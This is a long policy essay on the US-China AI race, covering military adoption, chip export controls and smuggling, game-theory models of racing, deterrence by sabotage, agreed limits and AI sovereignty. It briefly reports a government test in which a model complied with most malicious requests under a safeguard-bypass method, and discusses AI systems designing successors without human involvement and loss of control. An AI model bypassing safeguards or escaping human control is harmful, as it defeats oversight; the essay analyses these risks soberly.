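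Anthropic and Ding disagree most about how fast armies adopt new technology. Anthropic says a regime could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Drone units in Ukraine update their software very quickly, but the replacement for the database behind the Minab strike is years late. An army probably can't use a better model much faster than it can fix the systems around it.

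A lead in models can therefore disappear before it reaches the battlefield. Suppose American companies develop a useful capability in January 2028 and Chinese companies follow a year later. If both armies need three years to adopt it, the American army will have it a year earlier. If China's army needs only two, both will have it at the same time. Amodei has suggested that China would be better at turning AI into military power. Ding thinks the United States would be better, partly because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, the United States could keep a military advantage even if its models were no better than China's.

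### Whether China is racing for the same goal

Chinese companies are competing near the frontier. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by a state-run newspaper, put the gap at about 3 per cent. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

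These figures are more compatible than they look, because a small gap in scores can mean a large difference in reliability. If the best American model scores 90 out of 100 on a test and a Chinese one scores 6 per cent less, or 84.6, the Chinese model makes 54 per cent more mistakes.

The Chinese government's goals are less clear. It has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, but its main policy, "AI+", promotes the use of AI in factories, offices and public services. The policy's targets, set in August 2025, are for how widely people use AI, not how capable the best model is.

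The government's treatment of American chips also looks unlike a sprint. Four months after Washington agreed to sell it H200s, China had received none, and Feith thinks Beijing's own resistance may be part of the reason. Some officials may have wanted to make Chinese companies buy from Huawei. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within two years would be unlikely to turn down good chips in order to help a domestic supplier. (Feith also suggests that Beijing was holding out for better chips or already getting them by other routes, which would fit a sprint.)

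American AI companies also have more resources than Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, which is in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

American companies, including Anthropic, lead frontier AI development. The claim that somebody will build it anyway is therefore mainly a prediction about them, and American law could slow them down without China overtaking at once. But Chinese companies are less than a year behind, so American law alone couldn't slow them for long without China overtaking. A Chinese government that isn't racing to build frontier AI now could also start once it saw what the strongest models can do. After Mythos appeared, one Chinese analyst said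 that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had set up a Gatling gun.

### Repression at home and coercion abroad

The claim that China's government would use AI for repression has the most evidence, because the government already does so. Anthropic also argues that dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch, inform and arrest, and that those people can refuse or get tired. Software that did most of the watching would remove one of the few limits on such a government.

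The police system in Xinjiang ran on ordinary software in 2019, years before today's models. Keeping China some months behind the frontier would probably make its surveillance a little more expensive and less thorough, but wouldn't stop it.

The evidence on coercion abroad is weaker. China has hacked foreign companies and government agencies, and Anthropic says China exports surveillance technology that helps other autocrats. Ding calls it a big leap from such exports to entrenched repression around the world, and cites scholars who compare the idea to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. Buying a Chinese model is unlikely to make a government spy on its citizens if it doesn't already want to. It could give a better tool to governments that do, but American companies would also sell one to some of them.

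### Checks on force when its use is secret

Courts, legislatures and newspapers can only check what they know about. Reporters and members of Congress sought answers about the Minab strike, but the Pentagon was still withholding its report more than seven months later. That delay is more than half of a 12-month lead in AI, so a government could finish misusing a secret model before anyone outside found out.

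The chip trade has tested the same institutions. Huang confirmed to senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had given $25 million to President Trump's ballroom project, a donation made a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Trump also holds millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. The timing doesn't prove that Nvidia got anything in return for the donation. Senators from both parties did question Huang in public and under oath, as Mollman (2026) describes in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, and no Chinese chief executive faces anything comparable.

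That comparison is the best defence of the fourth claim. An American judge struck down most of the government's measures against Anthropic, though an appeals court upheld one of them, and a Chinese company would have had no realistic chance of either ruling. But being better checked than China is a low standard, and a country with a commanding lead should meet a higher one. Fear of a capable rival also restrains a government, and a large lead is meant to reduce that fear. Anthropic writes that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, which is true of Chinese aggression but not of American aggression.

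Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, partly because it thought the law was inadequate, yet in May it wrote that elected governments should be responsible for shaping the rules of AI. A company can prefer American rule-making to Chinese and still refuse the American government a particular use. But it can't treat the checks on that government as adequate if it thinks existing law leaves Americans exposed.

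It is also unclear which countries belong to the group that should lead. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of advanced chips to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy.

### One military record, two arguments

People on both sides can appeal to the same events.

| Event | Argument for having a lead | Argument against trusting the leader |
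|---|---|---|
| US strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Iran | AI lets an army plan and strike faster than its enemy can respond | Staff relied on old data, and more than 150 people died at a school |
| Israel's use of Lavender | It found thousands of suspected militants whom analysts had never tracked | Officers approved names in seconds and bombed people at home |
| Ukraine's AI-guided drones | They help a smaller democracy resist an invader | They can spread quickly, with no agreed limits |
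| The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic | An army can't let a supplier decide what it may do | The government punished a company for setting conditions |

The two arguments are about different questions, so both can be right. If AI makes an army much more effective, carelessness with it also does more harm. Supporters who credit AI with the success of the opening strikes on Iran can't treat Minab, one of those strikes, as unrelated to AI. Critics are also inconsistent if they blame AI for mass killing in Gaza but call it useless in war.

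The case for distrust is better documented. The withheld report and Israel's looser casualty limits are on record, but nobody has published evidence that AI decided the outcome of a war. People who expect AI to give countries a lot of power have more reason to worry about these failures.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies release models with less testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It also thinks Chinese companies are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model from May 2025 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

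A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. In Anthropic's first scenario nobody slows down, and American companies keep releasing much stronger models as their lead grows. If a company is 18 months ahead of China but two months ahead of its nearest American competitor, it can pause for only two months before that competitor catches up. Keeping chips from China doesn't slow the American competitor. Only a law or an agreement that bound all the American companies would let them use more of their lead over China to slow down.

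Still, such a law would be easier to pass if China were far behind, because "China will overtake us" is a common argument against regulation. That is the best reason to think a lead could help, though formal models of AI races have produced mixed results on whether it would.

Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, while Ding warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Chip controls were in force and Chinese models were close behind at the time, so talks could begin without a large US lead or an end to the controls.

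### How chip controls are meant to work

Export controls aim to make compute scarce in China. Companies need a US licence to send advanced chips there, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse it. Separate controls cover the machines that make chips. Since 2019, for instance, the United States and the Netherlands have kept China from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. Chinese companies that can't buy the chips have less compute today, and they can't make up the shortage themselves without the machines.

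The rules have changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More types of chip covered | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's H20, designed for China, blocked | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 sales considered case by case | Looser |
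| May 2026 | Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries told they need licences | Closes a gap |
| November 2026 | New checks on overseas data centres and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption that the government would refuse license applications to export these chips to China. A seller must show, among other things, that its exports won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States, which would still let China buy up to a third of the chips sold in the two countries combined.

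Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing them. The November rule makes data centres and exporters check who owns their customers, and requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a higher risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### Evidence that the controls work

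The controls have clearly reduced China's supply of compute. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, close to Anthropic's figure. Executives at Chinese AI companies also say they are short of chips, and their statements are persuasive because the admission is unflattering.

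Smuggling has undone part of this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It bases one estimate on known cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and another on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but the plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

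Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US case against Supermicro staff has not been proved in court. Trade records offer some independent support for the allegations of diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Huang told the Senate in December that he believed smuggling was happening.

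Having less compute doesn't necessarily mean being far behind. Suppose a leader has *R* times as much compute as a follower, and better methods cut the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of *g* every year. The follower then catches up with the leader's current model after log(*R*)/log(*g*) years. Anthropic's 11-fold advantage gives a lead of 12 months if *g* is 11 and 24 months if *g* is 3.3. The other rows use Epoch AI's shares of compute and an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, of the American advantage in chips made in 2026 if none reached China.

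| American compute advantage | Lead if *g* is 11 | Lead if *g* is 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times (Epoch AI's shares) | 10 months | 20 months |
| 11 times (Anthropic's figure) | 12 months | 24 months |
| 21 times (IFP, low estimate) | 15 months | 31 months |
| 49 times (IFP, high estimate) | 19 months | 39 months |

Each doubling of the advantage adds only three and a half to seven months. The formula assumes that both sides learn new methods at the same time and put the same share of their compute into training. Anthropic expects the leader to pull further ahead, because more compute allows more experiments and AI increasingly helps to design its successors. If American companies can keep what they discover secret, the lead would be longer than in the table. So far the lead appears to be shorter, perhaps because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and distil American models.

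Supporters of controls can count almost any result in their favour, because they can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and call for closing loopholes if they keep up. The November rule offers a fairer test. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centres there with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. If Chinese companies lose much of this compute and still keep pace over the next year or two, compute matters less than Anthropic thinks.

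The controls may also push China to build its own chip industry faster. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable controls, so it would have pursued chips anyway. That is probably true of the government, but Chinese AI companies would have had much less reason to buy from Huawei if they could buy from Nvidia. IFP answers that Beijing would make them buy Chinese chips regardless, so American sales would add to China's total supply of chips.

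How much this risk matters depends on the argument's first claim. If AI transforms military power by 2028, a two-year delay could justify the risk of a stronger Huawei in 2036. If the effects take more than a decade, as Ding expects, the United States would have used up its main source of leverage before the technology mattered most.

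## Models of an AI race and alternatives to one country's lead

Those who argue that democracies should lead in AI treat its development as a race that somebody will win. Researchers have used game theory to work out when such a race would end in disaster. Others have proposed ways to avoid such a race, including threats of sabotage, agreements between the United States and China, a joint international project, and independent AI in more countries.

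### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

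A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose country A has a capability of 0.8, country B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A's score is its capability minus its safety level, or 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. B could overtake A by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, but it would then have slightly less than a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value just under 0.3. If B lets A win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3. B therefore has no reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

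If enmity rises to 1, B gets nothing from A's success and would take almost any risk to win. A can then maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

Chip controls are meant to widen the lead. If they doubled A's lead to 0.6 and enmity stayed at 0.5, A could take full precautions. But if they also doubled enmity to 1, A's safety level would be 0.6/1 = 0.6, the same as without the controls.

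The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
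| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

In the model, the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. A team that knows it is weak can see that it would win only by taking a big risk, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. The United States and China could therefore make a race more dangerous if they showed each other their progress without agreeing on any limits.

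These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides the whole outcome, that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and that the teams choose once, with no regulator and no chance to bargain. The name "enmity" is slightly misleading, because *e* measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. A government that thought a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing would have an *e* of 0.1, and any lead above 0.1 would let it take full precautions. The danger therefore depends heavily on what governments believe about the technology.

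### When each country would rather pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues extended the model to two countries that either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to maximise safety. They found that a pause can serve each country's own interest if the catastrophe is bad enough. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until scientists agree that it is safe.

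In a simplified version of the model, winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −4 to each country. The countries are equally capable, and if one races while the other pauses, the one that races always comes first.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| **Race** | 0.25 | −0.18 |

Each country prefers to match its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. With these payoffs, pausing makes sense only if a country is at least 63 per cent sure that its rival will pause too. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10, it needs to be only 27 per cent sure. If the loss is less than about 2.3, it should race even if it is certain that its rival will pause.

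Roussel and colleagues also describe an uneven case, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the follower races because it sees a chance to catch up. They think a mutual pause is becoming more likely and cite polls and open letters that show growing public concern. But their model depends on the beliefs of whoever makes the decision, and public concern is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping or an American president believes.

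### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions behind the argument for racing to superintelligence: that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They accept both for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be self-defeating, for three reasons:

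1. A rival that expected to end up at the winner's mercy would have reason to attack before the project was finished.
2. An AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm a nuclear power would give its developers very little time to learn how to control it.
3. The few people in charge of it would gain the same advantage over their own country's courts, voters and legislature. A democracy could win the race and stop being one.

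Supporters of an American lead can reply that they want only better technology than China's, not a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that this is a different aim. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lead of a year or two would decide the balance of power, because a rival that believed the claim would have the same reason to attack.

Another reply is that China will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If either outcome is equally disastrous for the United States, building it is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would make not building it the smaller risk.

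Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears. They add that AI is harder to count than missiles, which makes it easier for two countries to go to war, each expecting to win. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the fear of "trampling", in which a country uses a decisive lead in AI to destroy a rival's independence. The rival would find it hard to believe a promise not to do so.

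The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to attack a rival's project before it succeeds.

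In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which countries watch one another's AI projects and signal which activities they won't tolerate, above all letting AI design its successors without human involvement. If a rival goes ahead anyway, they respond in stages, which might start with covertly sabotaging a training run and end, as a last resort, with bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide, most AI companies have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile. They expect the threats to push countries towards inspections, which are less dangerous than sabotage.

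The threat may not be credible. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It's also unclear when a country should strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably observe each other's progress. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal lacks conditions necessary for stable deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat.

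Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But AI systems designing other AI systems would be harder to notice than a blackout, because they would be working inside a company's computers. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding tools already play a crucial part in AI engineering. There may be no clear moment when help from AI becomes a bid for dominance.

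In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later, the United States and Iran were at war. China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear weapons. The Minab strike also showed that intelligence can be poor even about a school in plain view, and a secret AI project would be much harder to assess.

Mazarr proposes that countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also calls for better intelligence, continued investment and stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks, and wants the United States to disperse and harden its data centres. If a rival country protected its data centres in a similar way and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as evidence of belligerence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once projects are well protected against hacking and covert sabotage,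 deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes.

The disagreement is partly about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance would justify a war. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, his approach would leave the country that is behind with few options.

### Agreed limits between the United States and China

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel for handling AI-related incidents, and they promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

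Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work.

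The agreement Bessent described would change very little. Officers were already involved when Israel approved names from Lavender, and people reviewed the target in Minab. A useful agreement would specify what a reviewer must check and how long the check must take. Even then, neither country could easily verify what happened inside the other's command centres.

Limits on building frontier AI might be easier to verify. Katzke and Futerman argue that countries can't control military AI in general, because it looks too much like civilian AI, but could control the largest training projects, which need huge data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors could count the chips, check where they are and examine what the largest clusters are used for. Countries could keep military computing in separate buildings so inspectors wouldn't see unrelated secrets.

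This would work only if inspectors knew where most of the chips were. Sales records could miss many of them, since Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips. Better training methods would also weaken any limit on chips. If the compute needed for a given model fell by a factor of 3.3 a year, a project that took 100,000 chips today would take about 9,000 in two years. At a factor of 11, it would take about 800. The limits would have to fall every year, and they would eventually cover ordinary businesses. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

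Verification needn't be perfect if cheating brings little benefit. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. The threshold was 63 per cent in the earlier example, which also used invented payoffs. How much verification is enough therefore depends on how bad each government thinks a race would be.

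Much of the public and some scientists strongly support limits. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban in October 2025, and 64 per cent of Americans it polled agreed that development should wait for proof of safety. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. That objection doesn't apply to a joint pause, but in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

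### A joint international project

Countries could merge their separate projects instead of limiting them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually means less risk, and a single team has no competitors. Katzke and Futerman mention a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI.

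Rivals have shared large scientific projects before. The United States, China, Russia and the European Union are among the members of ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France. ITER is many years late, which would matter less for a project whose members wanted to go slowly. It also has no immediate military use. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. China could raise a similar objection to a project that left American companies with most of the world's chips.

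A joint project would need the same inspections as a treaty, because its members would have to know that nobody was running a secret project. It would also need strong internal security, because a member government could otherwise copy the jointly funded model and leave.

Members would also have to agree on who controlled the result. The largest contributors would not accept equal votes for every country, but votes in proportion to money or chips would give the United States most of the control. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power applies too, since a project without competitors could be even harder to hold to account than a national one. No major government appears to be seriously pursuing such a project.

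### The June 2026 order and AI sovereignty

Countries without frontier models have a more immediate worry, which is losing access to foreign ones. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company said the government had not given it specific details of the national security concern (Dawn's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 models after US order* (2026)).

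The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Newsday reported that the ban concerned cybersecurity. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the more powerful model, only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved.

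The order may have been justified, since models that find flaws in software can help attackers, but it made no exception for citizens of allied countries. When the Pentagon banned Claude from its systems, it gave staff 180 days to remove it, whereas foreign customers lost Fable 5 almost at once. A hospital or ministry that relied on the model would have had no time to replace it. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the order.

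Such interruptions strengthen the case for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use the AI it needs without another government's permission. A country can seek this independence by training its own frontier models, running downloaded models in its own data centres, or keeping contracts with suppliers in more than one country.

Training frontier models is the most expensive option. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is outside the United States and China. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres, but Europe would still have to buy most of the chips from American companies. In the race model, each new frontier developer also raises the chance of disaster. In the table, that chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent when a third team joins two others and no team knows any team's capability, including its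 own.

Running downloaded models is cheaper and doesn't add a competitor at the frontier. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy that runs on a country's own computers, although its developer can withhold later versions. The models may also be less capable than the best American ones. This may not matter for routine translation or paperwork, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against an attacker with a better model.

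A government can check its independence without inspectors by disconnecting a ministry from foreign AI services for a week and recording which work stops. The test wouldn't reveal hidden flaws in a downloaded model, and it would be too short to show what happens when replacement chips run out.

### China's position and its draft export controls

China presents itself as the defender of countries that fear exclusion. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is also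 courting other countries with open-source AI.

This position serves China's interests. Equal access to technology would end the American chip controls, and freely available Chinese models make other countries less dependent on American companies. The 2023 initiative also includes no inspections to let outsiders check whether China follows its own principles.

On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls of its own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 new prohibitions and 26 new restrictions, and 23 of the 40 relate to AI. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

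China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Some of the prohibitions are ordinary, since few governments would let a company export an AI agent built for their armed forces. But the draft also shows that China, like the United States, reserves the right to decide which AI technology other countries may have.

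China's draft controls distinguish between transferring AI technology and providing a service (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but Chinese companies could need permission to install restricted models abroad. Relying on the service would leave a country less independent, because access to it is easier to cut off than a model in the country's own data centre.

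AsiaOne reported in October that technology already released as open source would be exempt, and that future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. A country that has downloaded a Chinese model could therefore keep using it. The country's access to the next model would depend partly on how China's government used the licensing rules.
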